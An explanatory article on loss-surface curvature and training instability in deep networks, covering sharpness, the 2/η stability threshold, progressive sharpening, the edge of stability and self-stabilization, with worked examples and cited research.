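# Late-stage training instability and phase changes in deep networks, seen in loss and curvature

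## Curvature of the loss and when gradient descent is stable

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples, and it often takes many thousands of small steps. The loss curve plots the network's error against the number of steps. The error usually falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards. On a long run it may also begin to oscillate, or jump to many times its previous value and come back, sometimes after a long stretch with no apparent change. Much of what researchers know about these episodes starts from an idea older than deep learning, that steps of a fixed size work only if the loss surface does not curve too sharply.

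### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Write θ for the list of all d weights. The training loss L(θ) is an average over the training examples of a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

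The learning rate η, also called the step size, sets how far each step goes.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and the Hessian describes how that slope changes as the weights move. For a network with d weights, the Hessian is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. Because this matrix is symmetric, it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. A small move along an eigenvector changes the gradient only along that direction, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector, the loss curves sharply upward if the eigenvalue is large and positive, barely curves if it is near zero, and curves downward if it is negative.

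The Hessian can have millions of eigenvalues, so researchers summarize them. Here, sharpness means only the largest eigenvalue of the training-loss Hessian, as in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021). Other papers, often on how well networks generalize, use the word for other quantities. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. A Hessian with eigenvalues 20 and 1 has sharpness 20, trace 21 and rank 2. One with eigenvalues 20 and −20 has the same sharpness and rank but a trace of zero, so strong positive and negative curvature can cancel to give a small trace. In practice, measured eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero, so the rank depends on the threshold for treating an eigenvalue as zero.

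Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, warn that the top few eigenvalues may not represent the whole loss surface in a network with millions of weights, so their software also estimates the trace and the full distribution of eigenvalues. The stability of gradient descent, though, depends first on the top eigenvalue.

### Where 2/η comes from

Take a single weight x and the loss ½ax², a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature a > 0. The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

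x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. If ηa is below 1, x moves towards the minimum without crossing it. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If ηa is exactly 2, x alternates between two points indefinitely. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the error grows exponentially while changing sign at every step. The stability threshold is therefore a curvature of 2/η.

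With many weights and a quadratic loss, the coordinate along each eigenvector follows this recursion independently, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make gradient descent diverge. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold 2/η is about 22.2. Each step multiplies the error by −0.8 along the sharp direction and by 0.91 along the flat one, so both errors shrink. At η = 0.11, the threshold drops to about 18.2. The error along the flat direction shrinks slightly faster, with a factor of 0.89 per step, but the factor along the sharp direction is −1.2, so gradient descent diverges.

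In that second run, the loss can fall for many steps even though training is unstable from the first step. Suppose the weights start at distance 1 from the minimum along the flat direction and only 0.001 along the sharp one. The loss starts at 0.5 and falls for 17 steps, to about 0.014, because progress along the flat direction outweighs the growth of a still tiny oscillation along the sharp one. Then the oscillation dominates the loss, which by step 30 is above its starting value. So a loss curve can turn upward well after the curvature became too high for the learning rate.

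If the eigenvalue a is negative, 1 − ηa exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate η, so the quadratic model diverges however small the step. It diverges without oscillating, and the loss falls because the weight is moving downhill from a maximum. Real networks do have negative eigenvalues, as measurements in language-model pretraining will show, but these alone do not mean that a run is about to spike.

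Near any given point, the second-order Taylor expansion of a network's loss is a quadratic approximation whose curvature is given by the Hessian at that point. When the sharpness is above 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on this quadratic. On the network's actual loss, which is not quadratic, training usually does not diverge. The sharpness tends to rise to 2/η and hover there as training continues, a regime called the edge of stability.

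### Momentum moves the threshold

Few people train with the bare update. The commonest addition is momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction β of the previous one. In Boris Polyak's version, also known as the heavy ball, a velocity v accumulates the gradients:

v ← βv − η∇L(θ), then θ ← θ + v

With momentum, the next position on the parabola is (1 + β − ηa) times the current one, minus β times the one before. If x is multiplied by a constant r at every step, then r² − (1 + β − ηa)r + β = 0. Stability ends when a root reaches −1, at ηa = 2 + 2β, so the curvature threshold is (2 + 2β)/η. For the common choice β = 0.9, this is 3.8/η, nearly double the 2/η of plain gradient descent. The run that diverged at η = 0.11 would now converge, since its threshold rises to about 34.5.

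*Why Momentum Really Works* points out that momentum also produces its own oscillations. In the same example, plain gradient descent moves down the flat direction without overshooting, but with momentum at 0.9 the weight oscillates there too, and the oscillation shrinks by about 5 per cent at each step. An oscillating loss curve therefore does not by itself mean that a run is near its stability threshold.

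The formula for the stability threshold depends on how momentum is defined. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compares the conventions. If the velocity is a running average, so that each new gradient enters with weight 1 − β, the threshold becomes (2 + 2β)/(η(1 − β)), or 38/η at β = 0.9. This is ten times the threshold for gradients added at full weight, but only because averaging shrinks each gradient tenfold, so the nominal learning rate η overstates the real step by the same factor.

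### Mini-batches and Adam

Calculating the gradient over every training example at every step takes a lot of compute, so in practice each step uses a mini-batch, a random subsample of the examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The mini-batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient. Each mini-batch also has its own loss surface and Hessian, so a loss curve recorded batch by batch is jagged even when nothing is wrong. The derivation of the 2/η threshold assumed one fixed loss surface, so it does not carry over directly to SGD.

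Large models mostly train with Adam or one of its variants. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the method two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so after t steps Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get corrected values m̂ and v̂. The update is

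θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

with suggested settings η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the last a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The v here is not a velocity; the letter is standard in both places.)

Multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, because the constant cancels between m̂ and √v̂. A weight usually doesn't move by much more than η in one step. The exception is when its gradient suddenly becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. At the default settings, the average of squares covers roughly the last thousand steps and the average of gradients about the last ten, so m̂ grows faster than √v̂ and the step can reach about 3.2η.

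Adam divides each weight's update by √v̂, which gives every weight its own learning rate. With these divisors held at their current values, stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where H is the ordinary Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix of divisors. The sharpness of H alone therefore doesn't determine whether Adam is stable. Cohen and colleagues compare the preconditioned Hessian's largest eigenvalue with 38/η, the threshold for averaged momentum at β₁ = 0.9.

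### Squared error, softmax and cross-entropy

The choice of loss function also affects the curvature. A classifier with k classes outputs k real-valued scores, called logits. With squared error, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the logits and their targets. Its second derivative with respect to each logit is 1, regardless of the logit's value.

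Cross-entropy uses the softmax function to turn the logits z into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Σₖ exp(zₖ). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so it is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Because no finite logits bring the loss to zero, a network that already classifies an example correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its final layer, which widens the gap between the correct logit and the rest. With two classes, the second derivative with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Confident predictions therefore flatten the loss as a function of the logits. Squared error has no such effect, so two runs that differ only in their loss function can have quite different curvature at the end of training.

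### Measuring curvature without the matrix

A network with ten million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, so in practice nobody stores it. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) showed how to compute the product of the Hessian with any vector u without forming the full matrix. The product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction u, and automatic differentiation, which is already used to compute gradients, can compute it exactly. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed these Hessian-vector products on three standard architectures. One product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library, and four to five times as long in PyTorch for two of the three architectures.

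Power iteration computes the sharpness from such products. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than the others, until only that component is left and the stretching factor is the eigenvalue. Convergence is slow when the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first is close to one. A random vector is also a poor starting point. *Taming Curvature* (2026) notes that its overlap with the top eigenvector is on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of weights, or about one part in three thousand for ten million weights. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that one to three iterations generally suffice when starting from the eigenvector found at the previous measurement. The same paper warns that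 power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so in rare cases it returns a negative eigenvalue, which is not the sharpness.

The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same Hessian-vector products. It keeps the successive directions, makes each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and after k products reduces the Hessian to a k × k matrix with nonzero entries only on and beside the diagonal. The extreme eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of the Hessian at both ends of the spectrum, including the most negative. Yao and colleagues estimate the trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages uᵀHu over random vectors u with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1.

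Even this is hard at the scale of large language models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) write that fast attention code such as Flash Attention typically lacks the second derivatives needed for Hessian-vector products, and that the iterative methods can fail to converge even after hundreds of rounds. They say most published measurements come from models with around ten million weights. As a substitute, they find the smallest learning rate at which a step along the next update direction would increase the loss, and divide 2 by it. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The result measures curvature along the update, which for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss cannot exceed the sharpness and may be well below it.

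### What "late" means

In papers on late-stage instability, "late" can mean simply after many training steps, or it can mean the terminal phase of training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, define this phase as starting at the epoch (one pass through the training data) when training error first reaches zero, while the loss is still above zero and keeps falling. Because some datasets contain wrong labels, they put the practical start at 99.9 per cent training accuracy, or 99.6 per cent for the large image collection ImageNet. A language model may never reach this phase, however long it trains, because the next word of a text is often unpredictable.

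"Late" can also mean after the learning rate has been cut, which most schedules do towards the end of training. Cutting η tenfold raises the threshold 2/η tenfold, so a network that was at the limit of stability is suddenly well within it. A stage of training can easily be late in more than one sense. Papyan and colleagues trained most of their networks for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after one third of the epochs and again after two thirds. In a run like that, a change in curvature near the end could come from fitting the data or from the schedule, and we can't tell which from its timing alone.

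### Three loss curves

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision network with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200, which is 2/η, around step 2,900. The loss then fluctuated over short spans but fell over long ones. Sampling noise cannot have caused the fluctuations, because full-batch training uses no mini-batches.

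A different network begins training with its sharpness already above 2/η. Its loss rises sharply once, within the first steps, then falls and stays low because the weights have moved to a flatter region. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behavior, called a catapult, in 2020. Cohen and colleagues remark that the oscillation in their run resembles a series of catapults as long as only one eigenvalue is above the threshold. On that view, the two curves have much the same cause even though they look different.

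A classifier trained with Adam can become unstable long after it has learned to classify every training example correctly. Its loss, by then close to zero, jumps by orders of magnitude, recovers, and jumps again some thousands of steps later. A single jump, viewed alone, could be mistaken for a catapult. But the network did not start training in a sharp region, and any flattening after the first jump did not prevent the second. Something must bring the instability back each time, and it could be the curvature of the loss, Adam's running averages, or even the rounding of very small numbers.

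## How sharpness rises, levels off and falls over a training run

Training often starts with the sharpness well below 2/η, where every step is stable. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness tended to climb as long as it was below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, training entered the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovered at or just above that value and the loss fluctuated over short spans but fell over long ones. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness often drops near the end of training.

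### The rise and the plateau

Their main example is a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and tanh activations, which keep each unit's output between −1 and 1. They trained it to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run they used squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose until the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly and training stopped.

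They then trained the same network at η = 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 200. When the sharpness reached 200, they paused training, recorded the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and resumed training while tracking the position of the weights along that direction. The weights oscillated with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic too sharp for the learning rate. The loss kept falling until the oscillations were large enough to affect it, and spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold.

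On a quadratic, the loss would have diverged. Here it came back down and continued to fall unevenly, because the oscillation lowers the sharpness through a feedback explained in the next section. Cohen and colleagues tested how long a quadratic approximation stays accurate. At six points in a squared-error run with η = 2/200, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation at the current weights and continued training. From steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, before the run had reached the threshold, training on the approximation closely matched training on the real loss. From steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, training on the approximation quickly diverged, while training on the real loss kept making progress.

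The pattern held for eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on the same 5,000 images, each with both loss functions, and for a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. But in networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input, the sharpness sometimes leveled off a little below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the kinks in such a network's loss make the Hessian a poor description of the loss even a short distance away. The sharpness also settled slightly further above 2/η with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the researchers don't know why.

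### What earlier papers had seen

Xing, Arpit and colleagues had already reported parts of this picture in 2018. In *A Walk with SGD*, they ran full-batch gradient descent on VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, and computed the loss at ten points on the line between each pair of successive weight settings. After about 15 steps the loss dipped in the middle of each line, and by about step 20 successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. They concluded that the weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley. On a quadratic, however, bouncing begins once the curvature passes 1/η, half the stability threshold, so bouncing alone does not show that a run has reached the threshold.

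The number 2/η also appeared the same year. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E trained one network on 1,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, and another on 1,000 images from a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent and squared error, trained until the loss was below 0.0001, and then measured the sharpness of the solutions.

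| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Final sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Final sharpness, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 198.9 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2 | diverged | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | diverged | 0.4 |

Stability requires only that the final sharpness be no greater than 2/η, so Wu and colleagues were surprised that nearly every value was right at that limit. They guessed that sharp minima might be far more numerous than flat ones. Progressive sharpening is a better explanation, and it also fits the one clear exception, FashionMNIST at η = 0.01, where training presumably finished before the sharpness got near the limit of 200.

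Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tracked curvature throughout training, mostly in mini-batch runs. The largest eigenvalues rose to a peak in the first epochs and then leveled off or declined. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave lower, earlier peaks. When they removed each step's component along the top eigenvector, training from the same weights reached a sharper region at about the same loss. When they kept only that component, training reached a flatter region but the loss rose. So in ordinary training, movement along the sharpest direction was holding the sharpness down. In a full-batch run on about 2,500 images, the curvature grew and then the accuracy suddenly dropped.

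Two years later, *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) presented a simplified model of early training. Its break-even point is the first moment when training is about to lose stability along the sharpest direction. The model assumes that sharpness rises until then and falls whenever training is unstable. For full-batch gradient descent, the break-even point comes at a sharpness of exactly 2/η. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions amount to a conjecture of the edge of stability. But the 2020 paper has no full-batch experiments, and with mini-batches the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that is as easy to predict.

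### Cutting the learning rate

The sharpness might level off at 2/η because each learning rate leads to a different region of weight space, where the network has little left to learn. The close match across learning rates in Wu and colleagues' results makes a coincidence unlikely, but they measured finished networks, so their results can't show what keeps the sharpness at that level during a run.

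Cohen and colleagues tested this by changing the learning rate partway through training. They trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until it was at the edge of stability, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

This test is decisive because the cut at step 6,000 changes only the step size, leaving the weights, the data, the loss surface and the Hessian the same. The sharpness rose after the cut, so neither that region of the loss surface nor training having run its course can explain why it had stayed near 200. The tendency to sharpen must have been present throughout the plateau, with the step size preventing any further increase. Cohen and colleagues compare the process to constrained optimization, in which gradient descent lowers the loss subject to a cap of 2/η on the sharpness. They repeated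 the cut at several points in training, with a convolutional ReLU network as well as the tanh network and with both loss functions. Each time the sharpness rose until it reached the new threshold or training ended.

Progressive sharpening should raise sharpness soon after a learning-rate cut, so a rise at that point in a curvature plot does not necessarily mean that the data or the model changed. This matters for language models because their learning rates usually decay over much of the run.

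### How high the sharpness would go

Cutting the learning rate η raises the 2/η limit on sharpness, and infinitely small steps would remove it. The path gradient descent would follow with such steps is called gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues approximated it with the Runge–Kutta method, a standard way of solving differential equations, and shortened the steps as the sharpness grew to keep them stable. For many networks, ordinary gradient descent stays close to this path until the sharpness reaches 2/η. When sharpness is plotted against the number of steps times η, the curves for different learning rates overlap until each reaches its own threshold. The highest sharpness on the gradient-flow path therefore determines which learning rates are small enough to avoid the edge of stability.

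For standard networks these learning rates are tiny. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the sharpness of a VGG with batch normalization (layers that rescale each unit's values using statistics from a batch of examples) rose from about 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the stability threshold is a sharpness of 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps, about one-fiftieth as many.

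Two other networks sharpened so much that following gradient flow to the end would have taken Cohen and colleagues too much computation. The sharpness of a VGG without batch normalization rose from 0.64 to 2,461.8 by the time the network reached 37.1 per cent accuracy. That of a residual network (a type with shortcut connections between layers) rose from 1.07 to 760.6 by 43.2 per cent. These figures are approximate because they come from about a tenth of the training images, but even if they were off by a few-fold, the stable learning rates would still be too small to be practical. For networks like these, full-batch training at any practical speed ends up at the edge of stability.

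An old rule of thumb is to set the learning rate at each step to one over the current sharpness, which keeps every step stable. On the small tanh network, this did worse than fixing the learning rate at one over the initial sharpness. As the sharpness grew, the rule kept lowering the learning rate, and the loss of speed outweighed the benefit of stability.

### Where sharpness rises less

Not every network sharpens this much. Cohen and colleagues used gradient flow to train tanh networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer, using five random initializations for each width. The wider networks generally reached a lower peak sharpness. Networks with one hidden layer sharpened less than networks with four, and small training sets produced less sharpening than large ones. When a network sharpens less, a learning rate that never brings it to the edge of stability may be reasonable.

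Theory also predicts little sharpening in infinitely wide networks. With suitably scaled weights, such a network behaves during training as if its output were a linear function of its weights, and its Hessian barely changes. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-Order Regression Models Exhibit Progressive Sharpening to the Edge of Stability*, showed that models whose outputs are quadratic in their weights, the next simplest case, can sharpen until their sharpness is near 2/η, even without the layered structure of a neural network.

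In a network with just two weights, u and v, fitting the data can raise the curvature. Suppose the output is uv, the target is 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², and both weights start at the same small positive value. Gradient flow keeps them equal, and when both equal w, the sharpness is w² + |2w² − 1|. It starts near 1, falls to 0.5 when w² = 0.5, and then climbs to 2 as the output reaches its target. It climbs because the output's sensitivity to each weight equals the other weight, and both weights grow as the network fits the target. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, found an early fall, progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in a two-layer linear network trained on a single example.

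The data matter too. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, studied linear networks with one unit per layer, trained with squared error. They defined the difficulty Q of a dataset as, in effect, the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a linear model fits every label exactly. For pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, Q averaged 0.22 with 100 images and 44.4 with 1,000. Their formula for the final sharpness under gradient flow is

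σ₁² Q^((D−1)/D) / N

where N is the number of examples, D the number of layers and σ₁ the largest singular value of the data matrix (a measure of how far the inputs stretch along their dominant direction). Extra depth raises this value when Q is above 1 and lowers it when Q is below 1. With 1,000 images, going from two layers to five takes the prediction from 5,243 to 16,391. With 100 images it drops from 365 to 231.

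The formula assumes much simpler networks than those used in practice, but it predicted differences between datasets fairly well in larger networks. Its correlation with measured sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network. Yoo and colleagues also confirmed the effects of depth and dataset size. They found no clear effect of width under squared error, so the effect of width may depend on the loss function.

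The learning rate can also prevent sharpening. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with large batches and ten optimizers, sweeping the learning rate over several orders of magnitude. Sharpness first fell and then rose, but only runs with intermediate learning rates ended sharper than they began. With the smallest learning rates, training progressed so slowly that sharpness was still in its initial fall when the runs ended after 200,000 steps. With the largest, the stability threshold was below the initial sharpness, so the network could not sharpen beyond its starting point.

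It is not yet known why real networks sharpen so persistently. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) proves that sharpness rises along most of the training path, but in a simplified setting. Cohen and colleagues deliberately did not address the cause in their 2024 paper on central flows. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), several leading theories explain how training keeps sharpness near 2/η, but not why sharpness reaches that value from an arbitrary starting point.

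### Why sharpness falls late under cross-entropy

When the tanh network was trained with cross-entropy at a very small learning rate, its sharpness rose for most of the run, then dropped as accuracy approached 100 per cent. With squared error, sharpness kept rising to the end. The results differ because cross-entropy flattens as predictions become confident, and the two-class case shows how this affects the Hessian.

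Let z be the network's single output and y the label, either 1 or −1. The margin m = yz is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence in the correct label. The probability given to the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), whose derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p). The loss −log p therefore has slope −(1 − p) and the second derivative p(1 − p) given earlier. This second derivative is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

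The Hessian describes curvature with respect to the weights, so the chain rule has to carry this factor back through the network. For one example,

Hessian = p(1 − p) ∇z∇zᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²z

where ∇z and ∇²z are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The first term, averaged over the examples, is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. In the measurements of Cohen and colleagues, its top eigenvalue was an excellent approximation to the sharpness. The second term also fades as the network grows confident, because ℓ′ has size 1 − p.

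The first term is the product of ∇z∇zᵀ and p(1 − p). Late in training, ∇z∇zᵀ grows because the network's outputs become more sensitive to its weights, but the product still shrinks because p(1 − p) falls exponentially with the margin. If an example has a margin of 5 and every weight in the final layer doubles, the margin becomes 10 and p(1 − p) falls by a factor of about 146. The squared length of ∇z grows at most fourfold, because doubling the final layer doubles the gradient for earlier weights and leaves the gradient for the final layer's own weights unchanged. The example's contribution to the Gauss–Newton matrix therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 36. Gradient descent tends to make this kind of change late in training because it keeps lowering the cross-entropy.

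The same thing happens with more than two classes, where the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. All of these entries go to zero as one probability approaches 1. With squared error, the second derivative stays at 1 and does not offset the growth of ∇z∇zᵀ, so sharpness does not fall late in training. Wu and colleagues had used squared error for a related reason. Cross-entropy's Hessian vanishes at the minima, so a quadratic approximation there gives no information about stability.

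Cohen and colleagues measured the two quantities separately while training a network to tell airplanes from automobiles. At the end of training, the margins of the ten examples they tracked rose, while the values of p(1 − p) and the sharpness both fell. But the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel kept rising. For a network with one output, this kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for each training example, and each entry is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights on two examples. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the average of ∇z∇zᵀ multiplied by the number of examples, so it leaves out the curvature of the loss function. The network's outputs were becoming more sensitive to its weights while the sharpness fell, so low sharpness does not imply low sensitivity.

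The factor p(1 − p) can also raise the sharpness if margins move towards zero. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that this happens in a tiny network for certain large learning rates and starting points. The sharpness increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η. In the last step before that, the margins shrink in absolute value from more than 5 to less than 0.5, which raises p(1 − p) from below 0.007 to above 0.23.

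Large margins do not always explain a fall in sharpness under cross-entropy. When Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network with mini-batches of eight images, the sharpness started to fall at a training accuracy of only 66 per cent and kept falling for most of the run. The network was still misclassifying a third of the images when the fall began, so large margins are an unlikely cause.

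## Why training at the stability threshold does not diverge

Gradient descent can recover from a sharpness above 2/η only because a network's loss is not quadratic, so its curvature varies from place to place. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that large oscillations push the weights towards places where the curvature is lower. They called this feedback self-stabilization.

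### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Choose a reference point where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η and the loss has no slope along the top eigenvector u. Let x be the displacement of the weights from that point along u, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. As on a parabola, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Substituting S = 2/η + y gives

x → −(1 + ηy)x

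So x changes sign at every step. Its size grows while y is positive and shrinks while y is negative.

The sharpness also changes as the weights move, and its gradient ∇S points in the direction of fastest increase. An ordinary downhill step of −η∇L changes the sharpness by −η∇L·∇S. Damian and colleagues write α for −∇L·∇S, so each such step adds ηα to y. When α is positive, moving downhill on the loss raises the sharpness, which is called progressive sharpening.

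The oscillation works against this. A displacement of x along u adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Because S depends on the other weights, this extra loss has a slope of its own, ½x²∇S, and gradient descent moves down it by −½ηx²∇S. That movement lowers the sharpness by ½ηβx², where β is the squared length of ∇S. Adding the two effects gives

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

The restoring term comes from the third derivative of the loss. The second derivative along the top Hessian eigenvector u is the sharpness S, so differentiating again gives ∇S, provided the largest eigenvalue is unique. The third derivative of a quadratic loss is zero, so a quadratic has no restoring term. The term depends on x², where x is the displacement along u, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Its small push towards lower sharpness therefore accumulates, while the much larger gradient component along u reverses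 at every step and nearly cancels.

The two effects balance when |x| = √(2α/β). Stronger sharpening requires a wider oscillation to hold it back.

### One cycle in numbers

With η = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 2000, the threshold is 200, the balance value of |x| is 0.1, and y changes by 0.1 − 10x² at each step. Starting from x = 0.01 and y = 0, the two updates give the following cycle.

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | What is happening |
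|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 200.0 | sharpness crosses the threshold |
| 50 | 0.033 | 204.9 | oscillation still small |
| 71 | 0.103 | 206.2 | sharpness peaks |
| 93 | 0.269 | 199.9 | oscillation peaks |
| 114 | 0.099 | 193.1 | sharpness bottoms out |
| 191 | 0.005 | 200.0 | sharpness crosses the threshold again |

For the first 50 steps the oscillation barely affects the sharpness, which climbs by almost 0.1 a step. The sharpness peaks when |x| passes the balance value. But it is still above 200 at that point, so the oscillation keeps growing for another 22 steps and overshoots the balance value by a factor of 2.7. The wide oscillation then pushes the sharpness well below the threshold, where the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness slowly starts to rise again.

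The extra loss from the oscillation is about x²/η, so at step 93 it is about seven times what it would be at balance. The loss spike therefore peaks just as the sharpness falls back through the threshold of 200. Measuring the sharpness only at that peak would give the threshold value and miss both the earlier rise and the later drop.

If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the size of x and the excess y follow a pair of differential equations that Damian and colleagues identify as a form of the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. These equations conserve the quantity

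z − log z − 1 + y²/α, where z = βx²/(2α)

so the cycle is a closed loop. With the numbers above, the loop reaches a sharpness of 206.0 and an |x| of 0.25, slightly less than the step-by-step calculation. The formula also shows that a smaller initial oscillation leads to a larger excursion. Starting from x = 0.001 raises the two peaks to about 209 and 0.34, because the sharpness has longer to climb before the oscillation is wide enough to stop it.

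### What the argument assumes

The derivation above simplifies by taking ∇S to be perpendicular to u and by placing both ∇L and ∇S in directions without curvature. The main theorem of Damian and colleagues drops these simplifications but needs other conditions:

- α stays positive, so that progressive sharpening continues.
- Only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold, with a clear gap below it.
- The fourth derivative of the loss is small enough for a third-order expansion to be accurate.
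- The loss has no unusually strong curvature or third-order effects in the remaining directions, and its negative eigenvalues are small beside the largest positive one.

Under these conditions, gradient descent stays close to a constrained path that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The guarantee requires that |x| not fall too far below its balance value, and it holds for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, or about one cycle. The theorem therefore does not prove that a whole training run converges.

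The loss falls in the long run because the constrained path restricts movement only along u and ∇S, so the network can keep learning in every other direction. The actual loss is the loss on this path plus x²/η. Over a few steps, x²/η accounts for most of the change in the loss, but it stays bounded while the loss on the path keeps falling.

To test these predictions, Damian and colleagues used squared error to train a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on sentences from film reviews. The predicted loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path closely matched the measurements. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled near its balance value.

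Some real runs violate the conditions. With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the fourth derivative was sometimes too large, so the researchers had to derive more general equations. ReLU networks have kinks where the third derivative does not exist. The most common problem is that progressive sharpening also raises the second and third eigenvalues to 2/η, and the motion becomes much more erratic.

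### The central flow

When k eigenvalues are at the threshold, the oscillations and curvatures involve on the order of k² interacting quantities, and the motion is often chaotic. In their 2024 paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues therefore modeled the time-averaged path of the weights instead of each oscillation.

Their derivation starts from the gradient at a point displaced by x along the top eigenvector:

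∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

Averaged over many steps, x is zero, so the middle term drops out. The average of x² is not zero. Writing σ² for it gives a differential equation for the average path, with one unit of time per training step:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

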